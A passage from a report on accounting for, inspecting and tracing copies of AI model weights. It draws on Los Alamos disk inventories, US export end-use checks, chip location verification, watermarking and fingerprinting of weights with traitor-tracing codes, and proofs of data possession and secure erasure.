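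Los Alamos aimed to have fewer than 2,000 disks and drives by the end of the 2006 fiscal year, partly by replacing many stand-alone computers with "diskless" ones. These keep classified data on central servers and give users no way to save it to a removable disk. Diskless computers leave fewer items to count and also prevent some copying. RAND's restricted interfaces for model weights work on the same principle.

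### Copying by authorised insiders

These reforms did not stop an insider from taking classified information. In 2006 a Los Alamos contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from the laboratory, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). She had been working on an archive of old documents. Police found printed pages and portable memory drives at her home during a drug investigation, and the laboratory had not noticed that anything was missing.

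An earlier case at Los Alamos resembles the theft of a model even more closely. In the 1990s Wen Ho Lee, a scientist in the weapons design division, copied large files of nuclear weapons computer code onto portable tapes. He had permission to use the files, and the originals stayed on the laboratory's computers. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. Prosecutors never charged him with giving the information to anyone. He said he had destroyed the missing tapes, but investigators did not find them and could not confirm his account.

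A perfect inventory would not have exposed either person, because every original was still in place. In its 2000 review, the oversight office had found that Livermore and Sandia had few measures to stop employees from making unauthorised copies, even of documents in the formal accounting system. It recommended combining better accounting with tighter control of copiers and data-transfer devices.

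The problem is worse for weights because copying a file leaves a trace only in the logs, if there are any, while taking a hard drive leaves an empty bag that a colleague may eventually find. A developer that has to choose should usually spend its money on monitoring the ways out of each location rather than on counting its known copies more often.

### Applying these methods to weights

Some of the classified system's methods would still help a developer. Each location should have a custodian who works outside the research team that uses the weights and has enough authority to refuse a senior researcher's request. The sender and recipient should both log each transfer and send their receipts to a third party, such as a central security office. These measures take little work when there are a few hundred entries.

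Requiring an inventory number, like a bar code, before the storage system writes any weights could repeat the mistake of 2004, because if a job gets a number and then crashes, the inventory will list a copy that does not exist. The number should stay provisional until the system has written the file and reported its hash. If no file appears within a day, the system should cancel the number and record the failed job.

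Surprise counts work best on a short list. If inspectors had arrived at Los Alamos without notice in the spring of 2004 and checked one entry in 20 at random, they would have had about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²) of picking at least one of the two false entries. To be sure of finding both, they would have had to check tens of thousands of disks in 733 rooms. The hypothetical developer could check all 416 of its entries every time, without giving the custodians a chance to prepare.

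## How governments check exported items after delivery

The US government relies on end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported item is at the location and with the recipient the exporter named. It uses these checks because it has no power to search a foreign company's warehouse the way Los Alamos could search its own rooms for missing disks. The Commerce Department checks goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. The State Department checks military equipment that companies sell abroad, and the Defense Department monitors equipment that the government itself transfers.

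### Commerce Department checks

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security makes pre-licence checks before it approves an export and post-shipment verifications after the goods arrive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) describes the process in an audit of export controls on Russia and Belarus. Specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments and buyers. An export control officer posted abroad, or sometimes an agent who travels from the United States, works with the host government to arrange a site visit. There, the officer or agent checks that the buyer can account for the goods and is using them as the licence and regulations allow.

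Each check gets one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that had gone to another user. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or had no office at its stated address.

After an unfavourable result, staff must open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal watch list, so that its future licence applications get closer scrutiny. An unverified company also goes on the watch list, and staff may nominate it for the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy US officials could not confirm. Exporters can't use licence exemptions to supply a company on the Unverified List, so the department can restrict a company without proving that any goods were diverted.

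The Bureau of Industry and Security made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks. Officers posted abroad made about 88 per cent of the 1,840. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, the bureau had 11 such officers and made 2,988 checks, or about 136 a year for each officer if they had made them all. Congress has since paid for more officers. GAO's *Export Controls* found that staffing gaps, limited training and potentially conflicting duties hampered the department's checks on exported firearms.

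The bureau checks only a small share of licence applications and exports. In 2025 it processed about 30,500 licence applications and made roughly one pre-licence check for every 565. Post-shipment verifications equalled about 6 per cent of the number of applications, but this overstates the coverage of licensed goods because officers also visit buyers whose goods needed no licence. In China and Hong Kong, officers made 174 checks in the 2024 fiscal year, or roughly one for every 10,000 of about 1.79 million exports, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's 2026 audit of export enforcement in China.

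The department objects to comparing the number of checks with all exports, since most exports are harmless or outside its authority. That is reasonable, because buyers of goods such as soya beans don't need visits. But it also rejected the auditors' recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage staff to rush.

### Why the failure rate is not an error rate

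In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, the bureau made 676 checks related mainly to Russia and Belarus. It rated 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, together 19.5 per cent of the total. Specialists chose those shipments because they looked suspicious, so the percentage can't be applied to US exports as a whole.

Suppose a country exports 10,000 controlled items and 500 of them look suspicious. Of those 500, 100 are diverted to the wrong user, as are 95 of the other 9,500, so the true rate of diversion is just under 2 per cent. If inspectors check only suspicious items, they will find diversion in about 20 per cent of cases, ten times the true rate, and they will miss the other 95 diverted items. They can estimate the overall rate only by checking a random sample of all the exports.

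Even comparing rates from different years is risky, because the way checks are selected can change. The auditors interviewed all eight specialists who chose the Russia and Belarus checks. One searched shipments from the previous 12 months, another went back five years, and none kept records of the analysis behind their choices.

### Checks that nobody finished

The bureau had trouble keeping track of its checks. Of 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open when the auditors looked, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors, partly because the bureau's computer system cannot send reminders about open checks.

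Staff also often failed to penalize companies after unverified checks. Of the 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus, 15 involved companies that staff never added to the watch list, and one addition took 706 days. Staff put companies from only eight of the checks on the Unverified List, and admitted that they should have nominated companies from another 19. One of those companies, supposedly based in Hong Kong, did not answer the request for a visit and had no premises there. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody submitted the nomination.

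### Blue Lantern

The State Department calls its programme Blue Lantern. The policy office of the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls manages it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and embassy staff usually make the visits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring* makes every export under a State Department licence subject to the programme, but the department checks only a selection. Staff try to confirm that the buyer exists, ordered the goods, stores them securely and uses them for the approved purpose.

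The department started more than 390 checks in 82 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It closed more than 350, and about 95 of those (27 per cent) were unfavourable. The most common reason was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, while 29 cases involved damaging information about the foreign party. In 20 cases, staff could not confirm that the foreign party had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that it existed. Five cases involved insecure storage. These figures add up to 118, more than the number of unfavourable checks, so some checks evidently had more than one reason. The department can respond by refusing a licence, removing a company from a licence, adding the company to its watch list or referring the case to its compliance office.

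Most of these reasons don't show that anything went astray. In the 2022 fiscal year, 30 per cent of 226 closed checks were unfavourable, but the department documented no diversion and only three unauthorised transfers, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. The regional rates are also unreliable. In South and Central Asia, the unfavourable share rose from 16.7 per cent to 50 per cent in 2025, but the region had only about 16 of the year's new checks, so a handful of cases could account for the whole change.

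### Golden Sentry and the weapons in Ukraine

The Defense Department's programme, Golden Sentry, comes closest to an inventory. For sensitive items such as Stinger and Javelin missiles and portable night-vision devices, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency requires counts by serial number and security assessments of storage sites. In peacetime, staff at a US defence cooperation office in the recipient country count the items within 90 days of delivery and every year after that. If they miss a deadline, the database marks the item "delinquent".

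The State Department is responsible for investigating any suspected misuse, unauthorised transfer or security failure, and for reporting violations to Congress. The Defense Department was tracking more than 150 such incidents in February 2025, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025).

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the normal counts impossible. US staff left the country just as thousands of additional missiles began to arrive. The Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that by 2 June 2023, counts were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in specially monitored items, or 59 per cent. In a sample of 303 items, US staff had counted 15 in Ukraine and 47 in a neighbouring country, while Ukrainian forces had counted 73. The evaluation attributed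 the overdue counts to staff shortages, limits on travel within Ukraine, poor checks on the database and the lack of any procedure for a war zone until December 2022.

An overdue item isn't necessarily lost. A missile may be in a depot that no American could reach, or a soldier may have fired it. The auditors did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons, so their figures neither support nor rule out claims of widespread smuggling.

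The share of items overdue for inventory had fallen from 60 per cent to 12 per cent by May 2024, according to the Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). The items still overdue were worth about $200 million. Much of the improvement came because Ukrainian forces had begun to send in quarterly inventories, which also let US staff take lost, destroyed and used items off the overdue list. Most of the items still overdue in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and the auditors thought Ukrainian forces had probably used many of them in combat.

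Both the Ukrainian reports and the American database had errors. Ukrainian personnel had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used up, then later reported them as on hand. Some weapons in the Ukrainian reports were missing from the American database. Records were especially weak for items transferred from other countries, 30 per cent of which had no inventory data. The State Department approved these transfers but often did not tell the staff who kept the database. A developer would have the same problem if its sales team let a customer share a model with an affiliate and forgot to tell the security team.

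According to a later evaluation by the Defense Department Office of Inspector General (2025), damaged Javelin launch units go back to American contractors for repair or dismantling only after the State Department gives written permission. Developers could likewise require licensees to get permission before moving or retiring a copy of the weights.

Monitoring also got worse in Israel. Defense News (2025) reported that the Defense Department had records for only 44 per cent of specially monitored items there in November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the Gaza war. Investigators again cited staffing and wartime conditions. An inspection system for weights should therefore plan for months when inspectors can't travel.

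### AI chips

Enforcement of export controls has become much stricter since the start of 2025. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes "a redoubled focus on enforcement", and some of the largest cases involve AI chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever, though the charges are unproven.

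An intermediary can pass a single inspection and then resell the items. An officer who inspected the first buyer soon after delivery could find every server in place, even if the company planned to ship them to China a month later. A second visit would reveal that the servers were gone, but the officer would need the host government's cooperation for both visits.

Pressure on the company can help win a foreign government's cooperation. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that it would put a company on the Unverified List if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, it could move the company to the Entity List, which brings much stricter licensing requirements. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in fiscal year 2023. The end of China's Covid restrictions probably contributed to the increase too.

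Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying it. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the round trip takes *t* and signals travel through fibre at speed *v*, the distance *d* between them can be no more than

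*d* = *vt*/2.

Light in fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within about 200 km of it. That rules out China but doesn't distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the Malaysian border. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a chip within range may fail the test if its connection is slow, but a distant chip can't pass by delaying its reply.

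Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building kill switches and backdoors into chips would give hackers and hostile states a way to attack them. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Location reporting requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, but foreign buyers may not trust that the chip does nothing else. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location.

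The method also can't locate a chip that has no network connection, and someone who extracted a chip's signing key could fake its location by responding from an ordinary computer near the server. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip, since a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet.

For weights, location reporting would be most useful as a condition for releasing an encryption key. The developer's log would then show roughly where each machine was when it received the key.

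### Inspecting a foreign licensee

Suppose the bank with a licence for release 3.1 is in Singapore. The US government could in principle check exported weights under export rule 4E091, but it isn't enforcing the rule. The developer could instead include inspections in the contract. An inspector visiting the bank could examine four main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could confirm | What it could miss |
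|---|---|---|
| Servers | The listed machines are there, and their files match the hash of release 3.1 | A disk that left before the visit, or a machine in another building |
| Logs | Which machines received the key and where recorded transfers went | A copy that nobody logged |
| Keys | The key server gives the key only to approved software | A key or readable weights that someone has extracted |
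| Staff lists | Who can reach the copy, and whether former employees have lost access | What someone with valid access did |

The main difference between weapons and model weights is that weights can be copied. An officer who finds the missile with the right serial number in a Ukrainian depot knows that nobody has sold it, but an inspector who finds release 3.1 on the bank's servers can't tell whether the bank has also given someone else an identical copy.

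Some invented numbers show how little the inspector learns from finding the declared copy. Say there is a 5 per cent chance beforehand that the licensee has passed its item on. For a missile, finding the right one in place reduces that to almost zero. For weights, the chance is still 5 per cent, because the inspector would have found the declared copy either way. Suppose the logs, keys and staff lists would reveal 60 per cent of secret transfers and never raise a false alarm. If they reveal nothing, the chance falls to

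(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 2 per cent.

The inspector should therefore spend most of the visit on records and interviews rather than on checking that the declared files are there. A careful cheat would leave fewer traces, so the real reduction could be smaller.

Advance notice of an inspection is a bigger problem for weights than for servers. Moving a room of servers takes trucks and leaves empty racks, but someone could carry off a compressed copy of release 3.1 on a pocket-sized drive the night before. The bank could also edit its logs without detection, unless it had already been sending the latest value of their hash chain to the developer. An unannounced visit would be better, but the host government might not allow one.

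A frontier developer could check a much larger share of its foreign licensees than the US checks of its exported goods, because it is likely to have far fewer licensees than the US has exporters. Visiting 50 licensees twice a year would take 100 visits, fewer than the 136 checks per officer at the Commerce Department. Inspections of logs and key servers would take longer and require technical training, so the developer might need several inspectors. Because they would visit every licensee, their results would give the actual failure rate for the whole group.

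A licensee that refuses a visit, or whose government blocks it, should face consequences even if nobody can prove that it passed the weights on. The developer could stop supplying new versions after 60 days and let the licensee's permission to use the encryption key expire 60 days later. The contract should set these deadlines, and the key server should enforce them automatically so that enforcement doesn't depend on someone remembering to update a list.

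## Tracing a leaked copy to its source

An inspector can visit every licensee and still miss a copy that one of them has passed on. If every holder received identical files, as with Meta's LLaMA, the developer can't tell from a leaked copy which holder it came from. To help trace leaks, a developer can give each holder a slightly different version of the weights and record who received which.

### How an unrecorded copy comes to light

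A leak is easiest to notice when someone posts the model publicly. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that somebody posted a link to a Mistral model on 4chan the day it leaked, and that outsiders soon guessed from its name and prompt format that it was Mistral's.

A developer may also notice an online service that behaves like its model. This is weaker evidence, because the operator may have distilled the model rather than obtained its weights. Investigators may find weights on a machine they seized for another reason, as police found classified pages from Los Alamos during a drug investigation. Or someone may tip off the developer, which is how Anthropic learned that contractors were misusing its models.

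The first two methods fail when the holder keeps the copy private, because there is nothing to download and outsiders cannot query the model. Seizures and tips can still expose a private copy, but both depend on luck. A government that ran a stolen model on a closed network could probably hide it for years. A watermark would not help anyone find that copy, since it only helps to identify a copy that somebody has already found.

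Sometimes a holder discovers the loss itself, though it may not learn the extent until later. Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for customers, found on 6 October 2026 that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, the company reported no sign of access to customers' models. Intruders then got into a development machine on 24 October, and on 10 November the company confirmed that outsiders had accessed incomplete weights belonging to some customers, according to 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026).

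### Marking each holder's copy

A watermark for weights is a small pattern that makes no noticeable difference to how the model works. To mark release 3.1 for 50 outside holders, the developer would do the following:

1. It generates a secret key, which determines where in the weights the pattern goes, and a different pattern for each holder.
2. It makes 50 versions of the model, adjusting the weights slightly in each to include that holder's pattern.
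3. It tests each version to check that performance has not suffered.
4. It records which holder received which pattern, and stores the key separately from the inventory.
5. When a leaked copy turns up, it uses the key to score the copy against all 50 patterns.
6. It names a holder only if one score is above a threshold that it fixed in advance.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, describe one way to calculate the score. They marked a layer of 73,728 weights in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. If *w* is the list of weights in that layer, the score for holder *j* is

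*r*ⱼ = (*w*ᵀ*Ds*ⱼ) / ‖*w*ᵀ*D*‖.

Here *D* is a secret table of random numbers that condenses the layer to 1,000 numbers, and *s*ⱼ is the holder's pattern, also 1,000 numbers long. During training, each copy was rewarded for raising its holder's score. The score should be close to 1 for the right holder and close to 0 for everyone else, with a typical chance variation of about 0.03 (1/√1,000). If *c* holders average their copies, each of their scores falls to about 1/√*c*, which is 0.71 for two holders and 0.5 for four, both still far above chance.

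This test requires the leaked files, so it would work on a public posting or a seized disk, but not on a service that only returns the model's outputs.

### How long the mark must be

Six bits are enough to give 50 holders different numbers, because five allow only 32 combinations and six allow 64. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2013) explains that *n* holders generally need about log₂ *n* bits. Nine bits would cover all 416 entries in the hypothetical developer's inventory.

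Such a short mark would be dangerous to rely on. If further training scrambled it so that each bit came out at random, the result would still match one of the 50 holders 78 per cent of the time (50/64), and the developer would blame an innocent holder. If each holder instead had a random 40-bit number, a scrambled mark would match one of them about once in 22 billion cases.

Holders are harder to trace when they work together. Two of them can compare their files to find the parts of the mark that differ, then mix the two versions to produce a copy that matches neither. But comparing the files doesn't reveal the parts of the mark they share. *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) uses this limitation to design codes that still identify at least one of the colluders.

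For each position in the code, the developer secretly picks a probability *p*, usually near 0 or 1, and gives each holder a 1 with that probability. It later scores every holder by how well their bits match those in the leaked copy, and a rare match counts for more than a common one. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) analyses one version of this scoring. If *p* is 0.1, a holder with a 1 gains three points if the leaked copy also has a 1 and loses three if it has a 0, while a holder with a 0 gains or loses a third of a point. An innocent holder's gains and losses cancel out on average. The colluders' combined score keeps growing because every bit in the leaked copy came from one of them.

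The number of bits required is

ℓ = *d* *c*² ln(*n*/ε),

where *c* is the largest number of colluders the developer wants to guard against, *n* is the number of holders and ε is the false-accusation rate, or the chance of accusing at least one innocent holder. Tardos's original code had *d* = 100. Laarhoven and de Weger proved that 23.79 is enough for any group of two or more, and that *d* falls to about 4.93 for very large groups. With 50 holders, two colluders and a false-accusation rate of 1 in 1,000, the code needs 23.79 × 4 × 10.82 ≈ 1,030 bits. An innocent holder's total would typically be within about 32 points of zero, and the developer would accuse only holders with more than about 174.

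| Colluders | Bits for a false-accusation rate of 1 in 1,000 | Bits for 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,030 | 1,690 |
| 3 | 2,320 | 3,800 |
| 5 | 6,440 | 10,540 |
| 10 | 25,740 | 42,170 |

Guarding against more colluders takes many more bits, but making false accusations a thousand times rarer takes only 64 per cent more, so a developer has little reason to accept the higher rate. The false accusation rate can't reach zero, however, because no code of fixed length can trace two or more colluders with certainty.

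The proofs also assume that colluders do not alter the parts of the mark their copies share. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González found that this is not always true of neural networks, since merging two copies can change behaviour that both had in common. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes that Tardos's code is not robust if an attacker can erase some of the bits, but that a later variant is. A developer would need that variant to trace an incomplete set of weights like the one taken from Fireworks AI.

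### Testing a service through its answers

To identify the model behind an online service, the developer needs a mark that shows in the model's answers. The developer can train each holder's copy to give unusual answers to certain questions, then ask the service those questions as an ordinary customer would. Researchers call these question-and-answer pairs fingerprints.

The questions have to look natural, or the operator could filter them out. The answers must be unlikely from any other model, but not so strange that training this model to give them damages it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) skips the original model's most likely words, which together account for 80 per cent of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. On average, the original model would have given the chosen word only 1.4 per cent of the time.

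If the developer asks *M* questions and treats *m* matches as proof, the chance that an unrelated model passes is at most

exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²),

where *k* is the number of words from which it chose each answer, in this case three. Suppose the developer asks 50 questions and gets 30 matches, because the thief's fine-tuning has wiped out the rest. An unrelated model would do this well at most once in about 1,200 tests. But the developer has to try all 50 holders' sets of questions, which raises the chance of a false match to as much as 4 per cent. With 100 questions and 60 matches, the chance over all 50 sets falls to about 1 in 30,000.

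Each question is safe to use only once, since the operator may recognise it and block it or train the model not to give the answer. A copy with 8,192 fingerprints would allow about 80 tests of 100 questions each. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González reduce the number of questions per test by updating the odds after every answer and stopping once the odds justify accusing a holder or clearing the model. They suggest using the answers to support a demand for the weight files, then confirming the result in the weights, which can hold a much longer mark. A developer would still need a court or a cooperative operator to get the files.

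### What the marks survive

Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without significantly reducing its performance. Earlier methods could add about 100. When the researchers fine-tuned a model containing 8,192 fingerprints on an ordinary set of instructions, more than 60 per cent of the fingerprints survived.

There was some trade-off between fingerprint survival and model performance. With 1,024 fingerprints, 77 per cent survived and the model scored 61.1 on a set of standard benchmarks. When the researchers left out the steps that protect performance, 97 per cent survived but the score fell to 58.0. Some of the researchers work at Sentient, which has a stake in the method because it is developing a platform for licensing fingerprinted models.

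They also tested collusion, with 2,048 copies of a model. Instead of giving each copy its own fingerprints, they gave each fingerprint to a random quarter of the copies, so that any three colluders would share some. They almost always identified at least one of the three once each copy had about 500 fingerprints. They left testing collusion combined with fine-tuning for future work, although real thieves could easily do both.

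Other researchers report even better results. In *EmbTracker*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) marked models for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data and each receives a copy. They traced a copy to the right recipient nearly every time, including after fine-tuning, compression and pruning (deleting some of the weights). The marks typically reduced performance by 1 to 2 per cent. *CLMTracing* (2025) describes marks for models that write code. It reports verifying a mark with as few as ten questions, but warns that merging a marked model with another may weaken the mark.

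The inventors ran all of these tests themselves, and a mark that survives each change separately may not survive several in a row. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no standard benchmark for combinations such as compression followed by fine-tuning. It also reports that any one of the common changes can make watermarks in a model's output undetectable. These watermarks are poor evidence against a particular holder. They are meant to identify text or images that a model has produced, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that people can remove or forge them fairly easily.

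Nasery and colleagues' results may also not hold for much larger models. Release 3.1 has a trillion parameters, 125 times as many as the model in their main experiments. They saw little loss of performance in models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but a developer should run its own tests before relying on a mark.

### Ancestry without a mark

A developer that never marked its model may still be able to prove that a suspect model was derived from it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of the training data. Models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled its data randomly, an unrelated model should not show this pattern. The developer can therefore check whether the suspect model has memorized later texts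 better than earlier ones, and compare the result with thousands of random reshufflings of the order. The test can work by querying the suspect model or, in some cases, by using only text the model has produced.

Researchers with access to the files can also test whether two models were trained independently, or reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights. *Open Technical Problems* notes that these methods don't yet handle models merged from several parents, that they struggle with models of different designs, and that someone could deliberately obscure a model's origins. Checking every model on Hugging Face against every other would take millions of comparisons, though a frontier developer would only need to compare new uploads with its own few releases.

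An ancestry test can show that a model came from release 3.1, but not which of the 50 holders leaked it, because all their copies have the same ancestry. Accidental differences between copies sometimes narrow the list. For example, if the leaked files match the 4-bit version and only three holders received that version, the developer has three suspects even without a watermark.

Weights can also contain unintentional traces. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in six models published by four Chinese companies, according to Antipov's *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (2026). These traces reflect the hardware that developers used, so they would rarely identify who leaked a file.

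### Before blaming a holder

A false-accusation rate that looks low for one test can be too high for routine monitoring. Suppose the developer checks 10,000 public models and services a year, all unrelated to release 3.1. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 per check, it would wrongly accuse somebody about ten times a year. At 1 in a million, it would do so about once a century. An innocent customer could lose its licence as a result, or an evaluator its reputation.

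Even a perfect match shows only which copy leaked, not who was responsible. The bank's version of release 3.1 could have leaked through a dishonest employee, a hacker or a subcontractor's backup. It could also have leaked from the developer, which made the marked version and may have kept it. The developer should delete its own copy after delivery, or list it in the inventory and keep it as secure as any other.

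The bank might also suspect the developer of choosing a key afterwards to fit the accusation. To rule this out, the developer can give a hash of the key and the list of patterns to an independent party before sending any weights. An expert could later check that the key and list haven't changed and repeat the test. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) proposes another protection for companies that host a licensed model. The host gets a signed permission for every request, which it can produce if someone accuses it of unlicensed use. That might suit a public service, but a bank or a ministry probably wouldn't want to report every question its staff ask.

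Mistral's public statement about its leak would not have met this standard, because the company did not say whether the watermark had led it to the customer it blamed. If every customer had the same mark, it would have shown only that the model was Mistral's. The mark also did not prevent the upload or slow the model's spread. By the time Mistral confirmed the leak, somebody had made an uncompressed version. The new files would have had different hashes, so a search for the original hash would have missed them. It is not publicly known whether the watermark survived the conversion.

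### Marked copies and the shared hash

Marking each copy makes routine checks harder. If 50 holders have identical files, an inspector can compare every copy with one published hash. Marking gives each copy a different hash, so a mismatch with the published one no longer shows that anything is wrong.

The simplest solution is to record a separate hash for each holder and sign each version. The bank's inspector would compare the bank's files with the bank's hash. This confirms that the files haven't changed since delivery, but it doesn't show that the bank and an outside evaluator have the same model apart from the marks. That might matter to a regulator because an evaluator's safety tests are of little use if customers receive a different model. The developer could let a trusted inspector repeat the marking from the shared original and check that it produces the bank's version. The inspector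 would have to learn the secret pattern or run the check in a secure enclave that reveals only the result.

Another option is to confine each copy's mark to a few blocks of weights and hash each block separately. Everyone could then check most of the model against a shared list of hashes. But any holder could see which blocks in their copy didn't match the list, and would know to look for the mark there. Spreading the mark over the whole model hides it better and leaves more of the mark in an incomplete copy, but then no block would match the shared list.

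Marked copies also take more work to maintain. The developer has to test and encrypt 50 slightly different models, and an update that replaces a holder's weights exactly will erase the mark unless the developer prepares a separate update for each holder. Identical files with a single hash are probably more useful for the ten serving clusters that run the same release under the developer's monitoring. Marks are worth the extra work for copies that go to outside holders, whose logs the developer may never see.

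## What an outside inspector could prove

An inspector who visits the bank can prove almost conclusively that it has its copy of release 3.1 by asking test questions about the files. To prove that the bank deleted the copy when its licence ended, the inspector needs temporary control of the bank's hardware. No test of the declared copy can prove that the bank has no other copy.

### Proving that a holder has the copy

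A hash of the bank's files proves little by itself, because the bank could compute it once, delete the files and send the same 32 bytes every month. The inspector has to ask for something different each time. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, devised a way to do this for customers who leave files with a storage company and want to know that it still has them. A company might hide an accidental loss to protect its reputation, or discard files that nobody opens and sell the space again. The test has five steps:

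1. The owner splits the file into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a tag, or short check value, for each block.
2. The owner gives the blocks and tags to the storage company and keeps the key.
3. To test the company, the owner picks some blocks at random.
4. The company combines those blocks and their tags into one short proof, which it can't produce without the blocks.
5. The owner checks the proof with the key.

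The owner can repeat the test as often as needed without keeping or downloading the file. The request and the proof are each slightly more than one kilobit long, according to *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer account by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues.

If a share *m* of the blocks is missing and the owner asks about *c* of them, the chance of catching the company is at least

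1 − (1 − *m*)ᶜ.

If 1 per cent of the blocks are missing, an inspector who checks 460 random blocks has about a 99 per cent chance of detecting the loss. The number of blocks needed depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the file. The 8-bit version of release 3.1 has 250 million blocks of 4 KB, and 460 of them come to less than 2 MB. But if only one block in 10,000 is missing, the same check will detect the loss less than 5 per cent of the time. Ateniese and colleagues deal with this by adding redundant data to the file beforehand, so that the owner can repair any loss too small to detect.

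To check one copy of a model, the inspector could have the bank hash the whole file together with a fresh random number, which takes several minutes on a fast disk. The developer still has the weights, so it can compute the correct hash for comparison. Sampling is more useful for checking the hypothetical developer's 5,000 disk caches, or the archive of a company that has promised to preserve its retired models.

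Either test shows that the bank can retrieve the data, but not where the data are stored. The bank could answer from a machine in another city. It could also lose one of two identical disks and use the other to answer for both, hiding a loss that an inventory should expose. The developer can prevent this substitution by encrypting each disk differently under keys that the bank's staff can't read, so that one disk's blocks can't be used to answer questions about the other.

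### Certificates of deletion

Companies usually prove deletion with a certificate. The main American guidance on erasing storage is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), which NIST issued in September 2025 to replace a 2014 version. The public draft that Chandramouli and Hibbard released that July describes three methods:

- Clearing overwrites the parts of a drive that a user can reach, which stops simple attempts at recovery.
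- Purging makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory but may leave the drive usable.
- Destroying does the same and leaves the drive unable to store anything.

Clearing is a poor choice for weights on flash drives, because old data may remain in spare capacity that users can't address. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage and 900 GB available to the user, which leaves 124 GB where old data may remain. The draft also advises against shredding or pulverising drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because each fragment of a modern drive can hold so much. Alternatives include melting and incineration.

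Erasing the encryption key takes a fraction of a second and may be the only workable method in a cloud, where the customer can't reach the physical disks. But it works only if the data was encrypted before it was written to the disk and the organisation erases every copy of the key. The draft warns against relying on it for devices whose keys have been backed up, unless the organisation is confident about how and where those backups were kept.

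A full certificate lists the drive's manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool used, how staff checked the result, and who did so, when and where. An inspector can match the serial number to the delivery record and watch the drive being melted. This is strong evidence about that drive. But Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if an organisation hasn't tracked its drives all along, its certificates show only that it erased those particular drives. The guidance assumes that an organisation already knows where its sensitive data are. The cloud partner whose software copied release 3.1 to a second region could produce flawless certificates for both sites on its list and still have two copies left.

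### Proofs of secure erasure

A certificate depends on the honesty of whoever signs it. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), proposed a test that a dishonest device can't pass. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, and the device must send all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that keeps anything else has to drop some of the random data and guess it later. If it keeps *b* bits of old data, it guesses right with probability

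2⁻ᵇ,

which for a mere 100 bits is less than one in a million trillion trillion.

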